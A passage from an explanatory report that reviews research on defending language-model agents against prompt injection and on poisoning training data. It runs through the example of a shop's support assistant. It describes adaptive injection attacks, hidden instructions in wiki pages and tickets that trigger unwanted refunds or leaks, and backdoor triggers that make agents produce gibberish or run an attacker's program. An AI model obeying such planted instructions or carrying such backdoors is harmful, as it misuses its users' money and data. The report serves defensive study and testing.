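Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported a much better result for a detector in *PromptArmor*, a few months before Nasr and colleagues published. They asked a general-purpose language model, rather than a specially trained small classifier, to check text for an injection and copy out any it found. The software then deletes the copied passage and passes the rest to the agent, which can usually still finish the user's task.

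On AgentDojo, four standard attacks together succeeded in 54.5% of cases without a defence and in none with GPT-4.1 as the detector. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. GPT-3.5 performed much worse, missing 60% of the attacks until the researchers added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. It then missed 16%, but its false positive rate rose from almost zero to 11%.

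The researchers also ran an adaptive attack, in which a program called AgentVigil generated attack templates and refined them according to how often they got past PromptArmor. The five best templates succeeded in 0.34% of cases, compared with 37% on the same agent without the defence.

This test was fairer than one using a static list of attacks, but much weaker than those the other defences faced. A template has to work across many tasks, whereas the evolutionary search generated a new attack for each case and could use details of that case. No human attackers took part, and no attacking model was trained against the defence. Nasr and colleagues did not include PromptArmor among the 12 defences they tested, so nobody has shown that it fails under their methods. It looks like a good detector, but a client who wants to use it should ask the testers to write a new attack for each case.

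### Checking actions against the user's request

The defences so far mostly check whether a text looks or behaves like an injection, but an attacker can change how a text looks without changing what it tells the agent to do. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) argue that an agent should check whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite.

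They first measured seven existing defences on the small model Qwen3-4B. On average, the most successful static attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had chosen because they were vulnerable.

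Their own method, RETA, trains the agent to reason about the user's request each time a tool returns something, and to act only if the action serves that request. Under six kinds of adaptive attack, attack success rates stayed below 10%, averaging 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested.

The approach depends on a trustworthy user. If an employee asks the shop's assistant to summarise the day's tickets, the check can flag a refund to a stranger because it doesn't serve that request. It would allow a refund that a dishonest customer requested directly. It also wouldn't reliably catch the false wiki policy that allows triple refunds.

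### When more attacks make a weaker defence

Developers now generate training examples automatically. An attacking model tries thousands of injections on the agent, and the developer trains the agent to resist those that work. In November, He and colleagues used two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to test the expectation that a more successful attacking model produces better training material.

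PISmith and RL-Hammer each attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three kinds of attack not used in training. On 40 test tasks, the most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection 19 times and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection 11 times.

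In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report on the study, Zorz (2026) emphasises that the larger collection did worse in three of four setups. This is true, but the other differences were tiny. With a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the larger collection did worse by 11 tasks to 10 under reinforcement learning and by 8 to 6 under a simpler training method. With the simpler method on Qwen3-4B, it did better, by 5 to 6. The experiment shows that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it is only weak evidence that a bigger collection makes the defence worse.

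The researchers' explanation is that a generator rewarded for success finds one trick and reuses it. Both generators had rules to encourage variety, but these compared wording, so a generator could satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. To check, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, then measured how well the strategies in a collection accounted for attacks from outside it. For both generators, the measure soon stopped rising. The measure relies on a language model as grader, and nobody has compared its grades with human judgement. He and colleagues don't claim that lack of variety is the whole cause.

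### How PIPETTE trains an agent

PIPETTE changes both halves of the process. The attack generator earns an extra reward of

S × (1 − E),

where S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E, between 0 and 1, measures how well the strategies already collected explain it. A successful attack of a familiar kind earns almost nothing extra. On Qwen3-4B this produced the largest collection of all, 8,299 attacks, and also the best defence. With the same reinforcement learning as before, the worst case fell to 8 tasks in 40. So size does no harm if the attacks are varied.

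The second half deals with a side effect of training. An ordinary reward for the agent is

U × (1 − A),

where U is 1 if it completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that ignores the injection but then gives up scores 0, the same as one that the attacker hijacks. Agents trained with such crude signals can become too cautious to be useful. In the worst example, the simpler training method cut the share of harmless tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed from 40% to 15%.

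PIPETTE trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. For each token in the agent's output, it also compares how likely the model would be to produce that token if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it. Training then favours tokens that are more likely when the model is told to ignore the injection. This comparison works only in training, when the developer knows where the injection is.

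After the full training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on three of the four models. On the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, they succeeded 2.2% of the time, down from 47%. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more harmless tasks after the training, 65%, up from 62%.

The researchers then ran two adaptive searches on three of the models, with about 250 attempts per task. They used 40 tasks on which a static attack had already succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the results describe known weak spots rather than the average task. The table shows how many tasks the stronger search hijacked.

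| Model | Before PIPETTE | With an earlier trained defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 40 | 5 (MetaSecAlign) | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 12 (SecOPD) | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 40 | not tested | 4 |

These are large improvements, and performance on harmless tasks hardly dropped. But the attacker was a small model with 4 billion parameters, working from general instructions that did not mention PIPETTE. It could try repeatedly but did not know how the defence worked. MetaSecAlign lost only 5 tasks in 40 to this attacker, while the search by Nasr and colleagues, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks, succeeded against a larger version of it in 96% of cases. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that a stronger attacker might succeed against PIPETTE in more than 4 tasks in 40.

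### Developers' own figures

A company that rents its model can't retrain it this way and has to rely on the supplier's training. Some developers publish prompt-injection test results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The figures are useful only when reported with the kind of task, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows why a model's resistance to attack in a coding test can be a poor guide to its safety as an office assistant. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

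Later models did better. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded at a rate of 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. A buyer should check in the card whether 0.41% is the share of scenarios that an attacker ever breaks, which would be excellent, or the share of single attempts that succeed. In the second case, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed more than half the time if attempts are independent.

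Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside security company. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 when the attacker typed into the chat and higher ones when the attack arrived through tools and outside content. An attack through the shop's wiki or supplier PDFs would be of the second kind.

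Newer models have since come out, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and results for an older version don't apply to its successor. A good figure in the card is a reason to choose a model, but the testers should still attack the assistant the shop has built with it.

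## Defences that limit what an injected instruction can do

Sooner or later the shop's assistant will obey a planted instruction, because training and detectors don't reliably prevent it. The software around the model determines whether this harms the shop. If the payment system blocks transfers to new accounts, an instruction to send money to one will fail even if the assistant obeys it.

### Narrow permissions

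An agent needs only the tools and data for its job, and the software behind each tool can further limit what the agent does. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper in which 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere recommend building agents that can't solve arbitrary tasks.

An agent needs limits on what it can do after it logs in. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without settling which actions it may take there. Suppose the shop's assistant has one account with the payment system, and that account can refund any order. Anyone who fools the assistant can then do the same. A better design attaches the customer's identity to each refund request, outside the model's control. The payment system then checks that this customer placed the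 order, that its total refunds don't exceed its price, and that the money goes back to the card used for the purchase.

With these checks, a hidden instruction on the wiki can still trigger refunds nobody asked for, but the money goes to ordinary customers, not the intruder. A dishonest customer can still get a refund for an undamaged kettle, as they might by lying to a human employee.

One defence is to let the email tool send only to the address on the ticket. That would stop the assistant from sending the supplier password to a stranger, but the customer who wrote the ticket may be the attacker, and an ordinary reply to them could contain the password. The wiki search therefore also needs to run with the customer's permissions, so that the password page never reaches the model.

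Permissions are fairly easy to choose for a fixed job like this one. For a general-purpose agent, the software has to predict which tools each request will need. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentDyn* on 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent finds out what it has to do only along the way. One defence, Tool Filter, which picks the tools at the start, cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 38% to 4%. It also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 53% to 8%, because it removed tools the agent later needed. Progent, which updates permissions during the task, did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent still completed only 25% of the tasks, compared with 52% without Progent.

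### The Rule of Two

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. The software developer Simon Willison calls private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside a "lethal trifecta", since an attacker can use the second to send the first out through the third. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

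- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not act without human approval or some other reliable check.

The shop's assistant has A, B and C. It can't give up A, because its job is to read strangers' tickets. It could give up B by answering only from public help pages, but it would also have to lose the refund tool, because a payment system is a sensitive system. A shop that thought B covered only private data might keep the tool and wrongly believe it was safe. Alternatively, the assistant could give up C by drafting replies and refunds for an employee to send.

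An agent can also change its combination partway through. In Meta's example, it starts by browsing the internet without private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Systems are easy to misclassify. A wiki counts as untrustworthy input if a contractor with a stolen password can edit it. A reply that loads an image counts as external communication, as EchoLeak showed.

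Meta supports the rule with hypothetical examples and gives no measurements. It also says the rule addresses only the worst results of prompt injection. An assistant that can only draft may still give an employee a false summary of a ticket, and the employee may approve a bad refund without reading it.

### Human approval

Approval works best when software handles the easy cases first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The developer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The shop might block refunds above the order price, allow other refunds up to $100, and send the rest to an employee. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator has a similar arrangement, according to *The 2026 Singapore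 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Operator asks for approval before taking actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some tasks.

People who see too many approval requests stop reading them. The same document reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both consider this approval fatigue a core vulnerability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users' settings approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command whose effect was hard to work out.

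Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the wording and layout of a request matter. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one, a user had allowed an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool were both permitted, so the request looked harmless to anyone who didn't know where the file came from.

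| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 | 108 | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 39 | 105 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 29 | 103 | 33 seconds |

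More information clearly helped, although the last improvement, from 39 to 29, could be due to chance. Even with the best layout, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The experiment did not test the effect of tiredness. The volunteers worked for about 20 minutes and half of what they saw was bad, while a shop employee may see one bad refund in a thousand and has less reason to look closely. But an employee knows the business better than an unpaid volunteer does. Hossain and colleagues also had the software that traced each file's origin block actions with no person involved. For one agent, this reduced the share of cases in which an unsafe action took effect from 43% to 5%. Where the shop can write a restriction as a rule, it should have software enforce it and leave employees the cases that need judgement.

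For those cases, the request should show the order price, earlier refunds and the destination card, all taken from the payment records rather than from the assistant's own description, which may come from the attacker.

An assessor can test the approvers too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a request. Testers also put plausible but wrong requests in the queue, which the software blocks even if a reviewer approves them. If the shop's staff approve six of 20 planted refunds, the shop knows roughly how much it relies on its payment limits when staff miss a bad request.

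### How CaMeL keeps data out of the plan

CaMeL is the best-known attempt to build these limits into an agent's design. Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explain how it works. Suppose a shop employee asks an agent built with CaMeL to refund the order mentioned in ticket 4127 and email the customer.

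1. A planning model receives the employee's request and the list of tools, but never sees the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the ticket, finds the order number, looks up the order, refunds its price and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and makes the tool calls.
3. To find the order number, the interpreter passes the ticket to a second model, the reader. The reader has no tools. It returns a value in a fixed format, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the planner.
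4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything the program computes from that value inherits the labels, so the software still knows that the order number came from a customer's ticket.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function written by a developer. The policy looks at the values and their labels and allows or denies the call. The system can also ask the user.

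A hidden instruction in the ticket to email the price list to a competitor has no effect, because the program is already written and contains no such step. A different hidden instruction could still make the reader model return the wrong order number. Willison's earlier two-model design had the same weakness. An attacker couldn't add a step to the plan, but could redirect an email by changing the address that the reader model extracted from a document. CaMeL's labels are meant to prevent this. The shop could write a policy that rejects an order number taken from a ticket unless the ticket's author placed that order.

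Without that policy, the interpreter refunds the wrong order. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that writing and maintaining a policy for every tool is a burden on developers, and that there is a risk of tiring users with questions.

CaMeL also assumes that the person making the request is honest. If customers talk to the assistant directly, a dishonest customer can give the planner instructions. The shop could treat the whole ticket as untrusted data and have its software send the planner a fixed request to answer the ticket, but the planner would then have to write a program without any information about what the customer wants.

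### What CaMeL can no longer do

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the original tests on AgentDojo. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that it completed 67% of tasks. Later tests confirmed its security but found greater drawbacks.

| Test of CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
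| AgentDojo, original result as given by Tallam and Miller | 67% | Nearly none |
| AgentDojo, rerun in *SecureClaw* (2026) | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| AgentDojo, rerun by Nikolaou and colleagues with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 (51%) | Not tested |
| AgentDyn, on each of four models | 0 of 60 | 0 of 560 |

The tests used different models and adaptations of the code, which probably explains much of the spread on AgentDojo. Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own extension of it. Both failed on 22 tasks because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and both blocked another 17 even though there was no attack. A stronger planning model should reduce the first kind of failure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence for this on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage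 points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points on the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

A stronger model may not help with AgentDyn, where the next step depends on what the agent reads during the task. Li and colleagues count only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, so AgentDojo hardly tests this weakness. The perfect security score on AgentDyn is little evidence that the defence works, since it is hard to misuse an agent that completes no tasks.

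In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sort requests by how much they leave to outside text. A request may be complete in itself, such as a change of address. It may name the action but leave the details to a document, as when a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file. Or it may be open, leaving even the action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list" or "deal with today's tickets". With no defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 88% of cases with open requests and in at most 64% with the other kinds. Open requests are also the ones that CaMeL handles worst.

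The shop could avoid this problem by writing a fixed program for each of a few ticket types, such as refund, late delivery or general question, and having the reader sort tickets into those types. The programs couldn't handle unusual tickets, but those could go to an employee. Replies might also be slower, because *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences.

### Ways around the plan, and later designs

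An attacker who can't add a step to a program may still influence which of its steps run. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Their planner has to prepare for whatever might appear on the screen, so its programs average about 40 branches. When the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the agent followed the plan's step for closing cookie notices and clicked through to the attacker's site. In the shop, a ticket could make the reader choose the refund program for a general question, and the payment limits would then have to contain the loss.

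The guarantee can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinating agent followed their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, which included the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the instruction as part of a trusted request, and the agent emailed the data to the outsider. If the shop added a second agent to approve large refunds, a customer's words could also reach that agent inside a trusted request.

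Their repair gives each request two fields, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction field, and the receiving planner has no access to the data field. On a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the repair. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks without any defence, so the benchmark is not a hard test. The better argument for the repair is that it closes the route the researchers had found.

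Other designs try to recover some of the lost usefulness or to enforce rules that CaMeL can't express.

- Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before any of it runs, which allows rules about the order of steps. The shop could require that an approval comes before every refund above $100.
- Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, let the agent revise its plan after seeing results. Their system asks the user before private data goes to a new recipient and remembers the answer, which should reduce fatigue. It lowered task success by at most 10%, but it protects only the confidentiality of data and would not stop a wrong refund.
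- *SecureClaw* completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, twice as many as CaMeL in the same comparison, while allowing a small number of attacks.
- *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports usefulness similar to CaMeL's without a separate planner. AgentDojo counted one attack as successful because the agent, which had booked the right hotel, quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's.

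### An output filter with no recorded leaks

A much simpler check in application code produced a striking result in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a chatbot a system prompt containing three secrets, including a login token. An attacking program sent the chatbot 10 messages a round for up to 500 rounds, building each round on whatever had worked best. Both the chatbot and the attacking program used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers compared nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks and scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the prompt it revealed.

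| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | By round 9 |
| Screening of the user's messages | 39 |
| Rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's message | 84 |
| Stated priority of system prompt over user | 247 |
| Rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Never |
| All of these together | Never |
| All except the output filter | Never, but 23 of 5,000 attacks revealed something |

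The output filter blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues, who work for or with a company that sells AI security testing, conclude that it was the only defence that worked, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.) In the last row, however, the other defences together also kept all three secrets from appearing word for word, since each secret would have added 0.3 to the score and the highest score was 0.1.

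The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the scoring program both search for exact text. If the chatbot had spelled out the token letter by letter or translated a rule into French, the filter would have let the reply through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. The result therefore shows that the filter blocks exact matches. The researchers acknowledge that both programs miss paraphrases and encoded text, and they did not test long conversations or indirect injection.

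For the shop, such a filter would catch a supplier password copied straight into an email, but not a disguised one. Keeping the password out of the model's input would be safer, and the researchers also recommend this.

The filter cannot stop a wrong refund because the email to the customer contains no forbidden text. It says that a refund is on its way whether or not the customer deserves one. A check on the payment works much better. A model can express a secret in many ways, but it can only pay $400 by sending the payment system that amount in the expected format, so the system can compare the amount with the order price every time. The broader advice to enforce limits in application code therefore applies even better to refunds than to the secrets in the experiment, provided that the code checks the payment and not the reply.

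### Testing the limits without the model

OWASP's test of the tool layer leaves out the model. The testers work in a copy of the shop's system and send the access-control software any call that an attacker in control of the model could send. Suppose a customer, Ana, has bought a $40 kettle and a $150 coffee machine. Each row below is a separate case, and the testers restore the records between cases.

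| Call sent in Ana's session | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Refund $40 for the kettle to the card that paid | Pay |
| Refund $40.01 for the kettle | Reject |
| Refund $25 for the kettle, twice | Pay once, then reject |
| Refund $40 for the kettle to a different card | Reject |
| Refund another customer's order | Reject |
| Refund $150 for the coffee machine with no approval | Hold for an employee |
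| Get approval for a $110 refund, then request $150 | Reject |
| Search the wiki for the supplier password | Return nothing |
| Send an email to an address that isn't on the ticket | Reject |

The first row is included because a payment system that rejected everything would pass most of the other tests. The seventh checks that an approval covers only the exact action the employee saw, which Hossain and colleagues' design also requires.

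Testers usually need to try each of these calls only once, unlike a prompt injection, because the software applies a fixed rule. Timing is an exception, because if two $25 refunds arrive at once, the system may approve both before recording either. Testers should therefore send some calls together. They should also check the payment records, in case the system returns an error but pays anyway.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran a test of this kind on an agent that handles security alerts. They wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants by hand and gave them to two policy checkers, with no model involved. Their own checker caught all seven unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL's caught one. The low score was expected, because they had chosen rules that CaMeL was not designed to express, but they could tell from each miss which rule the checker lacked. Likewise, if the $40.01 refund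 goes through in a client's test, a programmer knows what to fix.

These calls don't rule out other ways for the assistant to reach the money. Testers should try the assistant's credentials directly on the payment system, and look for command lines, other tools and shared files that bypass the checks, like the shared store that exposed Cline's publishing credentials. They should then run a few injections through the complete assistant to confirm that its calls pass through the layer already tested and carry the right customer's identity.

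A refund for a kettle that the customer falsely reports as cracked will pass the check in every row of the table. The shop can ask for a photograph or limit how much each customer may claim in a year without an employee's review. The testers can then add that limit to their list of calls.

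## Poisoning and where it enters a system

The refund checks also limit the damage if someone tampered with the model, or with the pages it reads, before the first customer wrote in. This kind of tampering, called poisoning, changes a model's training data or weights, or the stored material it relies on, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can do this at several points, from the public web, where most training text comes from, to the shop's own wiki. The point of entry largely determines whether the shop can find and undo the damage.

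### General damage, backdoors and poisoned tasks

Some poisoning simply makes a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupt. They compared perplexity on clean text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

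Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If the model's errors changed smoothly with the data, a would normally be 2, and halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time, so one small experiment is a poor guide to the damage in a larger model. This kind of sabotage takes a larger share of bad data than a targeted attack, and ordinary quality tests should reveal it.

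A backdoor is much harder to notice. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or other condition that the attacker chose. A poisoned support assistant might handle every refund correctly except when a ticket mentions a certain nonsense word, so tests that never use that word would not reveal the backdoor.

Poisoning can also affect a whole task, with no trigger word. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmless examples and 10 poisoned ones, to make the models put a chosen word, such as the name of a country, into every poem they wrote. With the most effective version of the attack for each model, 11 of the 12 used the word in more than 70% of poems. The average over all versions was 38.8%. On unrelated tasks the word appeared in fewer than 0.5% of outputs on average.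 Larger models were not consistently safer. A shop's AI assistant poisoned this way might recommend one supplier's kettle whenever a customer asks for advice. An assessor can find this bias without guessing a secret word, but has to compare many answers to the same kind of question.

Training examples can poison a model without mentioning the subject they are meant to promote. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer in which a search or another model detected the subject. GPT-4.1 and other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still became much more likely to name that subject as their favourite.

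### Public web data

Anyone can publish text that may end up in pretraining data. An attacker can also take over some of the web addresses listed in a dataset, sometimes cheaply. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of images and captions, at about $60.

An attacker may not need to own a page at all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections. They looked for comments on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced comments in their saved copies with planted text and ran the pages through the software that prepares one open training set. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the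 filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

so about 0.13% of attempts would put a comment into the training data. That looks tiny, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the same training set. The estimate may be too high, because the researchers did not post on real websites, where spam protection might have stopped them. Other developers' filters will also give different rates.

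### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For larger models, which train on more text, that share would be an enormous amount of writing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

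The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that much text, which made eight combinations of model and data. Each combination had versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and each version was trained with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

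The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure success, the team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and treated an increase above 50 as a sign of noticeably broken text. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size, even for the smallest model, which had about a twentieth as much clean text as the largest. The team tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the minimum may be lower than 250.

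A second set of runs used a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, where the language switch worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. With a dataset of 1,000 examples,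 changing the size of the training steps lowered it from 90 to 20.

Further clean training weakened the backdoors. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more steps. On the Llama model, a long run of clean fine-tuning after the poisoned examples brought the rate close to zero. The team also imitated safety training with examples that answered German questions in English, the opposite of what the backdoor did. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the same method almost eliminated the backdoor on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But the team knew which behaviour to train against, and a developer who didn't would have to include suitable examples by luck.

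The backdoor in the main experiment produced gibberish, which is easy to measure during pretraining but would let an attacker do little beyond making the shop send unreadable emails. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make an agent pay a refund, that such a backdoor would survive a commercial developer's later training, or that the same number would work on models with more than 13 billion parameters.

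### From gibberish to harmful actions

Graf and colleagues used the figure of 250 to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need. At a 0.13% chance per attempt, getting 250 comments into the training data would take about 190,000 attempts, which automated software could manage. This probably makes the attack look too easy, because the planted comments averaged under 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

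Graf and colleagues also measured a subtler effect, a bias toward one company over a rival. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company, then compared the probabilities the models gave to each company's name in new sentences. For the largest model, the favoured company's name was more likely in 52.5% of comparisons without poisoning and 71.5% when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned. Clean instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, nearly removed the bias, lowering the figure to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model with the same tuning.

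A backdoor that makes an agent take actions proved more durable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained each model further, using only clean data, to act as an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

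| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file path containing a certain company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The figures give the share of prompts for which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure favors the attacker, because if attempts are independent, an agent that issues the command in 7% of attempts has about a 90% chance of issuing it at least once in 32. But an agent in real use also gets many attempts. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks.

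The company name is the more worrying trigger because it already appears on the target company's computers, so the attacker doesn't have to plant it after training. Hu and colleagues also found that ordinary prose stating the rule, such as a technical note, worked much better than sample conversations showing the agent obeying it. A filter that looks for conversations would miss the more dangerous documents.

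These results do not extend the 250-document finding to harmful actions. In this study, a poisoned share of 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger, in a single training run. Success rose with model size, but the largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether success keeps rising in commercial models. The fading slant in Graf and colleagues' models shows that size doesn't always help the attacker.

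### Fine-tuning data

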